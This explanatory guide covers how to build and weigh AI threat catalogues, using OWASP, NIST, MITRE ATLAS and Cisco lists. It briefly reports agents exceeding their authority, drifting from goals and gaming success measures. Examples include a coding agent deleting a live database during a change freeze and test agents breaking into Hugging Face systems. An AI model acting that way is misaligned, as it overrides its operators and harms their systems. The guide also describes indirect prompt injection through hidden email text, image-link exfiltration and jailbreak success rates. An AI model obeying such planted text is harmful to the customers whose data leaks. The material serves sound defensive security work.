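# Threat catalogues for AI systems: deciding which threats are credible enough to require controls

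## What a threat catalogue is and what it is used to decide

A threat catalogue is a structured list of the ways an AI system can be harmed, whether by an outside attacker, an employee, a supplier, an accident or the system itself. Each entry describes one threat under fixed headings, so that people who build, buy or inspect AI systems can ask the same questions about every threat. Companies use these catalogues to choose security measures before they put a system into service. Standards bodies and certifiers use them to decide which measures to require of everyone.

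One large open threat catalogue is the AI Exchange, run by OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes the listed threats as "attacks that could happen". Most of the difficulty is in deciding which of these possible attacks are credible enough to defend against, since many defences are expensive and some make a model less accurate. OWASP also reports many cases where people protected a system against threats that effectively did not matter for it.

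General computer security had this kind of list long before AI did. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first guide to the subject, the *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems*, in 2002 and withdrew it ten years later. Its replacement, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* of September 2012, has appendices on threat sources, threat events and vulnerabilities. In a bulletin that October, NIST (2012) pointed readers to the templates for documenting them. Lists made for AI followed roughly two decades after the first guide and multiplied quickly. They include MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack techniques, NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the OWASP project, which began in 2022. For the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), researchers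 found 72 risk assessments relating to AI, but none that covered AI-specific risks at every stage of a system's life.

### Two deployments

How much a given threat matters depends on who runs what, and two imagined companies are enough to show it.

In **Deployment A**, a company runs a customer-support agent on a model hosted by someone else. An agent is an AI system whose model can trigger actions through software tools without a person approving each one. This agent reads incoming email, looks up orders and accounts, and sends replies. The company cannot access the model's weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what a model does) or the machines that hold them.

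**Deployment B** is a company that fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on the company's own data) and now serves it to customers on 64 rented accelerators, the specialised chips on which large models run. The company holds the weights and the training data. It depends at least partly on the rental firm for the chips, their firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and the software that manages the machines.

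Under OWASP's division of labour, company A is responsible for its application: the prompts, the data it retrieves, the permissions of its tools, the handling of output and the monitoring. Company B is responsible for all of that and much more, including the integrity of the model files, the fine-tuning data, the isolation and patching of the serving system, and the decision to release a new version. Company A has less to manage, but its customers' emails leave the company in readable form because a hosted model has to process its input in clear text. OWASP notes that the host may still protect the emails better than the company could.

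### The basic terms, applied to one attack

Suppose a stranger emails company A's support address. The email contains an ordinary complaint and, below it in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up a named customer and send her details to the stranger. Company A's AI agent reads the whole email, including the hidden text, and sends the details.

In prompt injection, an attacker manipulates a model with crafted instructions. The injection is direct when the user types the instructions, and indirect when they arrive in material that the system feeds to the model, such as a web page or a job applicant's CV. An email from a stranger is a borderline case because the stranger is also, in a sense, the user. Treating it as indirect is safer because the system puts mail from anyone into the model's input.

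The *threat* is the event that could happen, such as an outsider getting the agent to disclose customer records. NIST's definition covers any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through an information system, and separates it from the *threat source*, which causes it. This is useful because one event can have many sources. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

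In 2012, NIST listed four types of threat source: hostile attacks, human errors, failures of an organisation's own equipment and software, and disasters or failures beyond its control. An AI agent that causes harm without any attacker fits none of these well, though software failure comes closest. OWASP's treatment of model behaviour covers only manipulation by attackers. A company that relied on OWASP's list alone could therefore overlook the possibility that its agent sends one customer's details to another by mistake.

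A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. Company A has two vulnerabilities. Its model does not reliably separate text it should process from instructions it should follow, and its lookup tool opens any account for anyone who asks. The company can fix only the tool. NIST also uses the term *predisposing condition* for a circumstance that makes harm more or less likely once an attack has begun. Company A's predisposing condition is that its agent can send email to any address.

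*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that someone attempts the attack within a stated period and the chance that an attempt does harm. If a company estimated the first at 50 per cent for a one-year period and the second at 10 per cent, multiplying them would give a likelihood of 5 per cent. But NIST prescribes no formula for combining them, so two companies with identical estimates may rank the same threat differently. OWASP uses the word differently, writing that a threat becomes a risk when it exploits a vulnerability. NIST's definition is better for decisions made in advance, because under it the risk exists before anything has gone wrong.

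A *control* is a safeguard that prevents, limits, detects or helps recover from a threat. (This differs from "AI control", researchers' term for containing a model that may work against its operators.) For company A, the obvious control is a lookup tool that opens only the verified sender's account. The check belongs in ordinary software outside the model, because a rule in the model's instructions would be open to the same manipulation as everything else the model reads.

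A *baseline* is the set of controls that every system in a category must have before anyone considers its particular threats. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and one privacy baseline that applies at every impact level. NIST describes them as a starting point. A baseline might well specify which employees can open customer records but not address the agent's own access.

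An *overlay* is a published set of additions and changes that adapt a baseline to one kind of system. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, a community with shared circumstances can use an overlay to agree on broadly supported controls. NIST is drafting overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents.

NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the risk that remains once the controls are in place. With the lookup tool restricted, a thief who has taken over a customer's mailbox can still obtain that customer's details. Somebody at company A has to decide whether to accept that risk.

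Newer US federal documents may say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older ones say "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". President Trump ordered federal agencies to make this change on 29 September 2026, as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. "SI" in a federal document can therefore mean a spam filter, and does not imply a machine more capable than people, which is what AI researchers usually mean by superintelligence. Agencies need not alter older documents. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition, which might modify or replace the statutory one, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes. The order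 also led NIST to rename its overlay project on 20 October 2026, from COSAiS to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS.

### A complete entry

Company A might record the attack as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Indirect prompt injection makes the support agent disclose customer data |
| Source | Outside attacker with an email account; no company login needed |
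| Target | The agent's behaviour and, through it, the customer records |
| Route | Instructions in an email, an attachment or a retrieved document that the system places in the model's input |
| Precondition | The agent reads text from outsiders, can open customer records, and can send data out by email or through links and images in its replies |
| Effect | Disclosure of personal data; loss of customers' trust; possible legal penalties |
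| Evidence | OWASP ranks prompt injection, mostly in its indirect form, as the key threat in most agentic systems. No incident on record at this company. Test of this agent outstanding |
| Controls | Lookup restricted to the verified sender's account; replies only to the address on file; no external links or images in replies; screening of incoming text; a log of every tool call |
| Owner | Head of support software; the model host answers for the model's own resistance to injection |
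| Review date | 30 April 2027, or at once if the model, prompt, tools or data sources change |

The precondition field deserves the most care. It lists three conditions, together also called the "lethal trifecta": text that an attacker can influence, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out. This particular theft fails if any one of them is missing, so several of the controls restrict what the agent can open and where it can write, and only one tries to recognise a malicious email. OWASP advises companies to assume that some injections will get past any filters they install, and to limit the damage those injections can do.

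The evidence field is the weakest part of the entry. It contains an expert community's judgement but no dated attack on a comparable agent. The judgement may be right, and the reasoning behind it is strong, but an assessor should be able to see what kind of evidence supports the entry. The review date matters because, as OWASP warns, a small update to a model, a prompt or a tool can invalidate earlier test results.

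### Four decisions that a list leaves open

Once it has the entry, company A still has to decide whether the threat applies to its system, whether the threat is credible, whether it requires a control beyond the baseline, and who must provide that control.

Whether a threat applies depends mostly on how the system is built. In NIST's example, an organisation without a database management system has no reason to worry about SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query. OWASP applies the same reasoning to AI. If a company's only concern is that its agent might leak sensitive data, and the agent has no means of sending data to an attacker, indirect prompt injection remains theoretical and the company need not treat the risk. The reasoning is sound, but the condition is harder to meet than it looks. OWASP points out that a reply containing a link to an image on the attacker's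 server can carry stolen data in the link's address, so a team could wrongly rule out the threat because its agent has no email tool. Judging whether a threat applies therefore requires detailed knowledge of the system, which a general list does not contain.

A threat that applies to a system is *credible* only if evidence and reasoning show that some relevant source could carry it out against that system. Credibility depends partly on motive and opportunity. OWASP contrasts a spammer, who gains by wording a message so that a filter misclassifies it, with a patient who submits a photograph of a rash and has nothing to gain from a wrong diagnosis. It adds that a patient might fake a rash in the hope of compensation from a restaurant. Records of past attacks are of limited help. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published 23 case studies that include both real attacks and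 proofs of concept, and its researchers acknowledged that the scarcity of real cases limited their conclusions. Their literature search ended in February 2024, so the count is old, but the difficulty is general. A list of attack names alone does not distinguish an attack that criminals use every week from one that a laboratory managed once. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough and defend that decision.

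Whether a credible threat calls for a control beyond the baseline depends on what the baseline already covers, how much harm is at stake and what the extra control would cost. OWASP sees no need to guard against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying the model, when the training data is not sensitive. A company can also avoid a risk by dropping the feature, transfer it to an insurer, or accept it. Company A has a fairly clear case for restricting its lookup tool, because a log of tool calls would help it investigate a leak but not stop one, and the restriction costs little. It can then write a control requirement, a statement specific enough for an assessor to check, such as "The lookup tool must refuse every account except that of the verified sender." "The agent must be secure against prompt injection" would not qualify, because no test could establish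 it.

The organisation must also decide who provides each control. By default, OWASP assigns this to the organisation that builds and deploys the system, with shared responsibility wherever another firm hosts a component. Company A can restrict its own tools immediately, but it cannot retrain the host's model. It therefore has to set the supplier a requirement for resistance to injection and check the supplier's evidence. OWASP acknowledges that model providers are typically not very open about their countermeasures. If the supplier's answers stay vague, company A can accept the risk, add its own protections or find another supplier. Company B similarly depends on the firm that rents out its accelerators. It can inspect its own model files, but it may have to rely on others' assurances about the state of the firmware.

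The two companies also reach different answers for the same entry. For company B, alteration of a model in service is a threat to its own servers, and it must install most of the controls itself, while for company A it is a reason to choose a supplier carefully. Both should record the reasons for their decisions, especially when they rule out a threat, because the next change to the system may invalidate those reasons.

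### What "mandatory" can mean

People who call a control mandatory may mean any of four things, and the consequences of leaving it out differ accordingly.

A threat catalogue may be required by law, in which case a regulator or a court can act against an organisation that does not comply. The requirement binds only the organisations that the law covers. NIST wrote its 2012 guide to satisfy the Federal Information Security Management Act, and its guidelines apply to all federal information systems except national security systems. Private companies are "encouraged" to consider them.

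Certification is voluntary, but a company that wants a certificate must meet the scheme's requirements and satisfy an auditor. OWASP describes ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, as focused on controls, and newer regulation such as the EU's AI Act as more concerned with outcomes. This difference affects how useful a catalogue is, because under outcome-focused regulation a company must show that it has reduced its risks sufficiently, and a completed checklist is not enough.

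Company A can impose requirements on its model host by contract, and company B can do the same with the owner of its accelerators. These requirements bind only the parties to the contract, and they are of little use unless the customer has a right to see evidence that they are being met.

A control can be *required by internal policy*, which management sets and can waive. A policy can be stricter than the law, and it is the quickest of the four to change when a new attack appears. It is also the easiest to suspend shortly before a product launch, unless the company has promised the same control to a customer or an auditor.

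## Describing the system and collecting its threats

A company can tell whether a threat applies to its system only if it knows what the system consists of and who controls each part. It therefore draws a diagram of the system, lists the assets, marks the boundaries where trust changes, and writes down who can reach each asset. Then it collects threats one boundary at a time. It doesn't start with the published lists because together they run to hundreds of entries, many of which concern equipment or data that a company like A does not hold.

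### Drawing the system

The system diagram needs a box for every component that stores, changes or passes on data, and an arrow for every flow between them. OWASP warns that security reviews become difficult when people treat "the AI" as one component, because an AI product is usually ordinary software built around data, models, prompts, document sources and tools.

In company A's system, an email arrives at the mail server. The agent application picks it up, adds the company's standing instructions and any documents it has retrieved, and sends the whole text to the model host. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it returns a request, the application opens the order or account and passes the result back to the model. When the model produces a reply, the application emails it.

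A drawing of this traffic alone would leave out the ways people change the system. Company A also needs boxes for the place where its developers edit the standing instructions, the store that holds the access key for the model host, and the log.

Company B's drawing has two halves. The first shows the company downloading an existing model and fine-tuning it on its own data to produce new weights. The second shows serving software loading those weights onto the 64 accelerators, receiving customers' prompts and returning answers. Both halves rest on the rental firm's machines and the management software the firm uses to start, stop and update them.

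Each box should also show who is responsible for it. OWASP advises against giving a whole product one label, because a single request may pass through a hosted model, a classifier the company runs itself and a third model it has fine-tuned. If company A put its own small spam filter in front of the agent, it would hold the filter's weights but not those of any other model.

### Assets, boundaries and access

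An asset is anything whose disclosure, alteration or loss would hurt the company or the people who depend on it. Company A's assets include customer records, incoming emails and the access key for the host. They also include the agent's ability to send email from the company's address, which a fraudster could exploit without stealing any data. Company B's assets include the model weights, the fine-tuning data, its customers' prompts and its computing capacity.

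The company should note which kind of harm matters for each asset. If company B started from a model that anyone can download, disclosing that model harms nobody, but a tampered copy could harm every customer.

A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between people or components that the company trusts to different degrees. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, map such boundaries for systems that combine language models with tools, retrieved documents and several cooperating agents. They conclude that these combinations vastly enlarge the area open to attack. Company A has at least four boundaries to mark:

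- where email from outside enters the application;
- where retrieved documents and order records enter the model's input, since a customer may have typed part of an order record;
- where text passes between the application and the model host;
- where the model's output reaches the tools.

The last of these is easy to miss because company A owns both the application that receives the model's output and the tools that act on it. But once the model has read a stranger's email, the stranger may have influenced its output. The tools should therefore treat a request from the model as no more trustworthy than the email.

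Company B has different boundaries. Model files, software packages and training data enter its development environment from outside. Customers' prompts enter the serving software, which must keep customers separate from one another. The rental firm's management software has access to the machines from a layer beneath Company B's own software.

The access list then records what each person or program can read, alter or switch off. The agent gets its own row, which records, as OWASP asks, what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges. Company A's list would show that strangers can put text in front of the model, developers can rewrite its instructions, and the host's staff may be able to read the emails. Company B's list would show that customers can send prompts and read answers, while engineers can copy the weights.

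These differences determine which attacks are possible. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide for security analysts, describes access to the model as the central variable in attacks on machine learning. Someone who can only query a public service can use fewer techniques than someone who has the weights.

### Collecting threats at each boundary

At each boundary, the team takes every person or program on the access list that can reach it and asks what they could read, alter, disable or misuse from there. Each answer becomes a candidate threat with a source, a route and an effect. The team then searches the published lists for methods it missed. At this stage it should rule out only threats that the system's structure makes impossible, because nobody has yet gathered the evidence needed to judge likelihood.

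At the boundary between company A's model and its tools, a stranger could make the agent open someone else's account or send fraudulent mail to other customers. Even without an attacker, the agent could send one customer's order details to another. At company B's boundary with the rental firm, an administrator could copy the weights or cut off the service, and a bad firmware update could do damage that company B would struggle to detect.

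Sorted into threat classes, the candidates for the two companies look quite different.

| Threat class | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Own entry | Own entry, since customers' applications may pass on text from strangers |
| Misuse of tools through a manipulated model | Own entry | Drops out, since customers who connect tools to the model control those tools |
| Poisoning of training data | Drops out, since the host holds the data | Own entry for the fine-tuning data; the original developer holds the rest |
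| Theft or alteration of weights | Drops out, since the host holds the weights | Own entry |
| Compute compromise | Drops out, since the host answers for the machines | Entry shared with the rental firm |
| Disclosure of customers' text | Own entry for the application and its logs; the host answers for its servers | Own entry; the rental firm answers for the layers beneath |
| Stolen passwords and other conventional attacks | Own entry | Own entry |

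When a class of threats "drops out," the company does not write a separate entry with its own technical controls, but the harm can still reach the company. If someone altered the host's weights, company A's agent might start to misbehave, and company A could not inspect the weights to find out why. It should therefore replace the missing classes with one entry about the supplier, such as "The model host fails to protect the model or the emails it processes."

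Theft of the host's weights comes closest to dropping out of company A's threat catalogue, because the host bears most of the loss. But a thief could still use the stolen weights to develop attacks in private and then try them on company A's agent.

These exclusions also depend on the current arrangement. If company A paid the host to fine-tune the model on old support emails, company A would be supplying training data and would need to put poisoning back on its list. OWASP treats fine-tuning a hosted model as a shared responsibility.

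The division of work between Company B and the rental firm is harder to define. NIST's draft guide to AI data centre security, SP 800-239, divides responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft puts more emphasis on the operators' obligations. Company B is both a tenant and a model owner, so each shared entry should state who does what.

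### What the main lists index

The main published lists differ mostly in what a single entry stands for.

In MITRE ATLAS, an entry is a technique, a method that an attacker uses. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate goals, and adds case studies and mitigations. CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques under 16 tactics in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also gives a total of 170, with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

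ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) recorded 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, so the number of techniques and sub-techniques rose by about half in eight months. Some of the additions came from Secure AI, a project with industry (Cunningham, 2026). MITRE reports that the project team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so any count soon goes out of date. CyberDefenders sensibly advises readers to cite the release they used.

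ATLAS is the best of these lists for seeing how attackers proceed, because its case studies show how techniques were used in particular attacks. But every entry begins with an adversary, so an agent's own mistakes don't fit naturally. A team also has to work out for itself which of its system's boundaries each technique crosses.

NIST's taxonomy is closer to a system of definitions. NIST (2026) released a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them, in addition to the general index. A company that uses the draft should record the edition, because the entries may change before publication.

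The previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), gives an idea of the contents. According to the OECD's summary, attackers seek to violate a system's availability, integrity or privacy. For models that classify or predict, the attacks are evasion (changing an input so that the model produces a wrong output), poisoning, and attacks on privacy. For generative models, the taxonomy also covers supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents.

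The dimensions work well as questions about a possible attacker. One of company B's paying customers can send prompts but cannot see the weights, knows what the documentation says, and might want to recover the fine-tuning data. These answers describe a privacy attack on the running service. A contractor who labels the fine-tuning data can carry out a poisoning attack without querying the model, by changing examples so that the model later fails on chosen inputs. Changing one answer produces another candidate threat, so the method can find combinations that nobody has reported but gives little evidence of whether anyone has tried them.

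OWASP's AI Exchange groups threats into those that arise through the model's input, those that arise during development, and conventional attacks on the running system. It covers every kind of AI, including rule-based systems, in more than 300 pages. Because contributors update it continuously, a company should keep the version it worked from, which OWASP offers as a PDF snapshot. OWASP's Top 10 for large language models is much shorter and is meant to raise awareness, not to serve as a company's threat catalogue. OWASP says the list is intentionally incomplete and, for example, does not cover the security of prompts.

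*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) organizes its list by what the attacker wants. It contains 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It also lists 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to tools), 22 supply-chain threats and 25 types of harmful content. None of the other lists devotes comparable space to harmful content.

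The ordering places each technique under a single objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many serve several. For instance, they file detection evasion under supply-chain compromise, but it helps with nearly every other objective. A team that read only the objectives it worried about could miss this technique.

Chang and colleagues also compare the lists on seven dimensions, and only Cisco's scores "Yes" on all of them. The comparison deserves some caution, partly because Cisco drew it up. It also gives ATLAS a "No" for systems with several agents or tools, even though MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents three months earlier.

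Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, published about nine months after the first version, adds an objective that the other lists largely leave out, for agents that go wrong with no identifiable instruction from outside. It has three techniques: exceeding the authority given, drifting to another goal, and gaming the measure of success. One of Cisco's examples is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and after repeated instructions to change nothing. Company A needs this part of the list, but it will have to write its own entry for a simple mix-up between two customers' orders, which does not fit neatly under any of the three techniques.

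Either company should probably start with the AI Exchange, because its groups correspond to places on the drawing. The company can then add methods and cases from ATLAS, and names and missing combinations from NIST's taxonomy. Company A should also add Cisco's techniques for agents. Tables that link threats to controls, such as MITRE's SAFE-AI and OWASP's crosswalk, become useful once the threats are settled.

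### Reducing 45 sources to 13 classes

A company may reasonably want a list shorter than any of these except the Top 10. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, reviews 45 academic and other sources and reduces the attacks in them to 13 classes with 24 variants.

Karagjaur set search terms and selection criteria in advance, extracted the attacks and countermeasures from each source, and combined the results. He then linked the attacks to the assets they damage, including the training data, the input, the model's parameters and the development process. For each asset he listed security requirements and countermeasures, so a reader can look up what a company owns and find what it should do. He also adapted his diagram of assets to Mistral Small, a model from the French developer Mistral, both run locally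 and served from Mistral's own platform. These two setups differ in much the same way as Companies B and A.

He validated the result in two ways. First, he compared his seven system assets with the components of Mistral Small 3.1. All but one were fully represented, giving a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1, consistent with six full marks and one half mark. Then he tried a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to ignore its safety restrictions, using 100 prompts from a public dataset. Of the applicable prompts, 78 per cent produced harmful output, and 70 per cent still did with the official safety measure switched on.

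The word "validated" overstates these results. The first shows that the diagram of assets fits one real model. The second shows that one kind of attack works on that model and that the safeguard made little difference. Neither tests the classification, which could still have gaps or overlapping classes. To test it directly, researchers could have several analysts classify the same set of newer attacks, then count how often the analysts agreed and how many attacks fitted no class. Until someone does that, the 13 classes are a convenient way to organise a catalogue, but they are little evidence of how many kinds of attack exist.

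### When to split an entry and when to merge

Cisco found its own categories hard to apply. The first version had separate objectives for prompt injection and jailbreaks, but Cisco now says that five researchers sorting the hardest attacks between the two would probably disagree. Many of the same methods serve both purposes. Forcing detection software to separate them made the labels worse and detection less reliable, so the second version puts both under one objective, Goal Hijacking. At a lower level, it still records differences that affect defence, such as where the input came from.

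A working rule is to give threats separate entries only when they need different controls. Company A needs one entry for instructions hidden in white text or tiny print, because the same restrictions on the agent limit the damage from either. Company B needs two entries for theft of the weights if an outsider might use a stolen password and a rental firm's technician might use the management software. The effect is the same, but company B can require stronger logins from its own staff, whereas it must negotiate limits on the technician's access.

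Deciding whether to split a threat into two entries is harder when its parts share only some controls. Suppose company A's agent might disclose a customer's details either because a stranger told it to or because it confused two accounts. Restricting the lookup tool to the verified sender's account helps with both. Screening incoming mail for malicious instructions helps only with the first, and testing the agent on customers with similar names helps only with the second. Two entries are better if each part needs at least one control that would do nothing for the other. In this example, a note would record that the entries share the lookup restriction.

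Cisco makes the same distinction between an agent that drifts from its task and one that an outside instruction has diverted, because the defences differ. The distinction is sound but can be hard to apply after an incident. An agent that read a poisoned document last week may appear to have drifted on its own until somebody finds the document. Company A therefore needs a separate entry for each threat, and logs good enough to tell them apart.

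An incident can also belong under more than one entry. During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cisco classifies the incident both as gaming the measure of success and as exceeding the authority given. Such an incident is evidence for both entries, so the catalogue doesn't need a third entry for it.

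A team can draft the entries with only a rough idea of the controls, then split or merge them again once it has chosen the controls. This avoids the rule's seeming circularity, where a team must know the controls before it can settle the entries it will choose them for. A sentence in each entry about what belongs in the neighbouring one also helps. Cisco does this at greater length, with a written specification for each category and examples of what does and doesn't belong in it.

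Very fine detail is rarely worth recording. Chang and colleagues omitted individual procedures, such as the encoding that disguises a malicious prompt, from their list because there are too many of them and they change too fast. Company A can mention just a few under "Route".

Reorganising a list can also break references to it. The code AITech-2.1 meant a jailbreak in the first version of Cisco's list, but in the second it means an agent that exceeds its authority. A company that recorded only the code now has the wrong threat in its catalogue, so each reference should give the list, version and threat name as well as the code.

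### Common errors in the first draft

A team that draws on several lists will almost certainly collect duplicates. The attack on company A's support agent is indirect prompt injection in NIST's taxonomy, an input threat in the AI Exchange and a form of Goal Hijacking in Cisco's list. A team that copied all three might give them different owners and ratings. Comparing the source, target and route fields usually reveals the duplicates. The team can keep one entry and record the other names in it, so that people can still find it. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* describes the mappings Cisco publishes from its own list to the others. These mappings save some work, but two linked entries may differ in breadth, so someone should read both before merging them.

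Effects listed as threats are harder to spot because published lists contain them too. Chang and colleagues' supply-chain list includes deserialisation, in which loading a saved model file runs code hidden inside it. A later group in the list includes "arbitrary code execution on load", the result of a successful attack of this kind. They describe that group as behaviours that turn a supply-chain compromise into operational impact, so the overlap is deliberate. But if company B copied all 22 items, it would count one event twice and look for two sets of controls.

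A simple way to check whether an entry describes a threat is to ask who would carry it out and by what route. "Data leak" answers neither question, so it belongs in the effect field of another entry. A list of effects is still useful for checking that the catalogue is complete. If company B fears that its service will stop and no entry leads to that effect, the company has missed a threat.

Leaving out conventional attacks is probably the most dangerous error, because a catalogue can look complete without them. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password can copy company B's weights without any AI-specific technique. A former employee of company A whose account still works can rewrite the agent's instructions.

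MITRE's list of conventional attacks, ATT&CK, is much larger than ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems in the October release. Few companies would want to copy them all into a catalogue for one AI system, and most should already have a general list of security threats. The team can go through that general list at each boundary, link to the entries that apply, and write a new one only where the AI system changes the target, the route or the harm. For example, Company B's existing entry for stolen passwords may list customer records as the target but omit the file of weights.

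## Judging whether a threat is credible

A team deciding which threats in its draft catalogue are credible has to ask whether each attack can work on its system, whether anyone would try it there, and how often harm would follow. A single rating of "high" or "low" merges the three answers, so a reader can't tell which of them the evidence supports.

### Feasibility, intent and likelihood

An attack is feasible if it can work given the access an attacker could get and the defences in place. A team can often test this. Suppose company A sends 200 emails with hidden instructions to a copy of its support agent, and six of them make the agent disclose another customer's details. At that 3 per cent success rate, an attacker who sent 50 such emails would have about a 78 per cent chance of at least one success, if each email succeeded or failed independently (1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78). Testing can show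 that an attack is feasible much more easily than it can rule one out. Even if all 200 test emails had failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent, which would give an attacker who sent 50 emails a roughly even chance of at least one success.

Whether anyone would try the attack depends on motive and opportunity. NIST assesses hostile sources by their capability, intent and targeting. It expects no attack from people who lack the ability and know it, who doubt that the attack would achieve their aims, or who are not targeting the organisation. The targeting criterion offers Company A little reassurance, because an attacker can send the same hidden instruction to thousands of support addresses without having heard of the company. NIST's own examples of threats also include attacks that use no knowledge of a particular victim's weaknesses.

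Accidents have no motive, so NIST asks about their range of possible effects. If company A worries that its agent will confuse two customers' orders, it can count the mix-ups in a test and work out how bad the worst one would be.

Likelihood is usually the hardest of the three to establish because it needs a rate. NIST offers five possible rules for combining the chance of an attempt with the chance that an attempt does harm: take the larger figure, the smaller, the chance of an attempt alone, the chance of harm alone, or a weighted average. In the earlier example of 50 and 10 per cent, these rules give between 10 and 50 per cent, whereas multiplication gave 5. If the figures are real probabilities, only multiplication gives the chance of harm. NIST's rules make more sense for rough grades such as "high" and "low", where taking the larger grade is cautious. NIST asks organisations to state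 which rule they used, and the result means very little if they don't.

Company A has no figure for the number of attempts, but it can still say that the attack is feasible and that many people would have a reason to try it. It should leave the likelihood blank until it has evidence to base an estimate on.

### Who has reported the threat

NIST's guide has a scale for how relevant a threat is to an organisation. Each definition begins with "The threat event or TTP". TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the attacker's methods. The table gives the rest of each definition, with an example for company A.

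| Value | Definition | What would justify it for the hidden-email attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | "has been seen by the organization" | Company A finds such an email in its own records |
| Expected | "has been seen by the organization's peers or partners" | Another retailer, or the model host, has received one |
| Anticipated | "has been reported by a trusted source" | A national cybersecurity agency reports such attacks |
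| Predicted | "has been predicted by a trusted source" | A respected expert body expects such attacks |
| Possible | "has been described by a somewhat credible source" | A little-known researcher describes the method |
| N/A | "is not currently applicable" | The agent cannot send data to outsiders by any route |

"N/A" also applies when detailed information shows that no adversary is likely to attempt the attack. This is a strong claim, so a company should have more evidence for it than being unable to think of a motive.

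The scale ranks threats by who has encountered or described them and how close those people are to the organisation, not by how well an attack works. If company A received an email with hidden instructions and its agent ignored them, the threat would be "Confirmed" even though the attack failed. Read literally, the definition would also cover an attack by company A's own testers. It is better to record a test as technical evidence and keep "Confirmed" for attempts by outsiders, since the two support different conclusions.

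NIST sets no cut-off for which threats to consider, and links the choice to an organisation's tolerance for risk. A cautious organisation considers threats with weaker evidence, while one that accepts more risk is more likely to require substantive evidence before it takes a threat seriously. Two companies can therefore agree on the evidence for a threat but disagree about whether to act. A company should choose its cut-off before it rates any threats, because otherwise it can move the cut-off whenever a threat looks expensive to treat.

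### What anyone has shown

Technical evidence needs a separate scale, and four levels are enough. MITRE added a similar scale with three levels to ATLAS in September 2025.

| Level of evidence | What supports the claim | Nearest rating in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Argued | Reasoning from how the system works | None |
| Shown in a laboratory | A successful experiment in a research setting | Feasible |
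| Shown on a production system | A successful test on a system in real use | Demonstrated |
| Seen in an attack | Use by a hostile person or group | Realized |

MITRE's "Demonstrated" rating corresponds only loosely to the third level. It covers techniques that worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or on a "realistic AI-enabled system", which could be a copy without the original's monitoring, rate limits and filters. A company should look up the demonstration before treating the rating as proof that a technique works on production systems.

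Users of ATLAS can now filter its techniques by these ratings. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the filter as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. The filter is convenient, but a team that displays only the Realized techniques could hide many that matter to it. For example, Company A needs to consider the misuse of an agent's tools and the leaking of sensitive data through a language model, but MITRE rates both as only Demonstrated in the July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (2026).

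Some of the ratings are also odd. MITRE rates phishing with deepfakes (synthetic voices, images or video) as Feasible, the lowest level, although the same entry lists many reported frauds, including an alleged loss of $25 million at the engineering firm Arup. The rating may be out of date, or MITRE may have withheld the top rating, Realized, because its definition refers to incidents that target AI-enabled systems and these frauds deceived people. Two other entries describe obtaining a model's standing instructions, but one is rated Feasible and the other Demonstrated. An assessor should read the whole entry and treat the rating as a summary that might be wrong.

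### Four threats on both scales

The next table rates four well-known threats, each for the company it mainly concerns. The ratings apply if neither company has seen the attack itself or heard of one from its peers. NIST leaves the distinction between "reported" and "predicted" to the reader. Here, "reported" means that someone has carried out the attack for real, and "predicted" means that a trusted source expects it.

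| Threat | Company | Technical evidence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A | At least shown on a realistic system | At least Predicted |
| Poisoning of training data | B | Seen in an attack | Anticipated |
| Model extraction by queries | B | Seen in an attack | Anticipated |
| Membership inference | B | Shown in a laboratory | Predicted |

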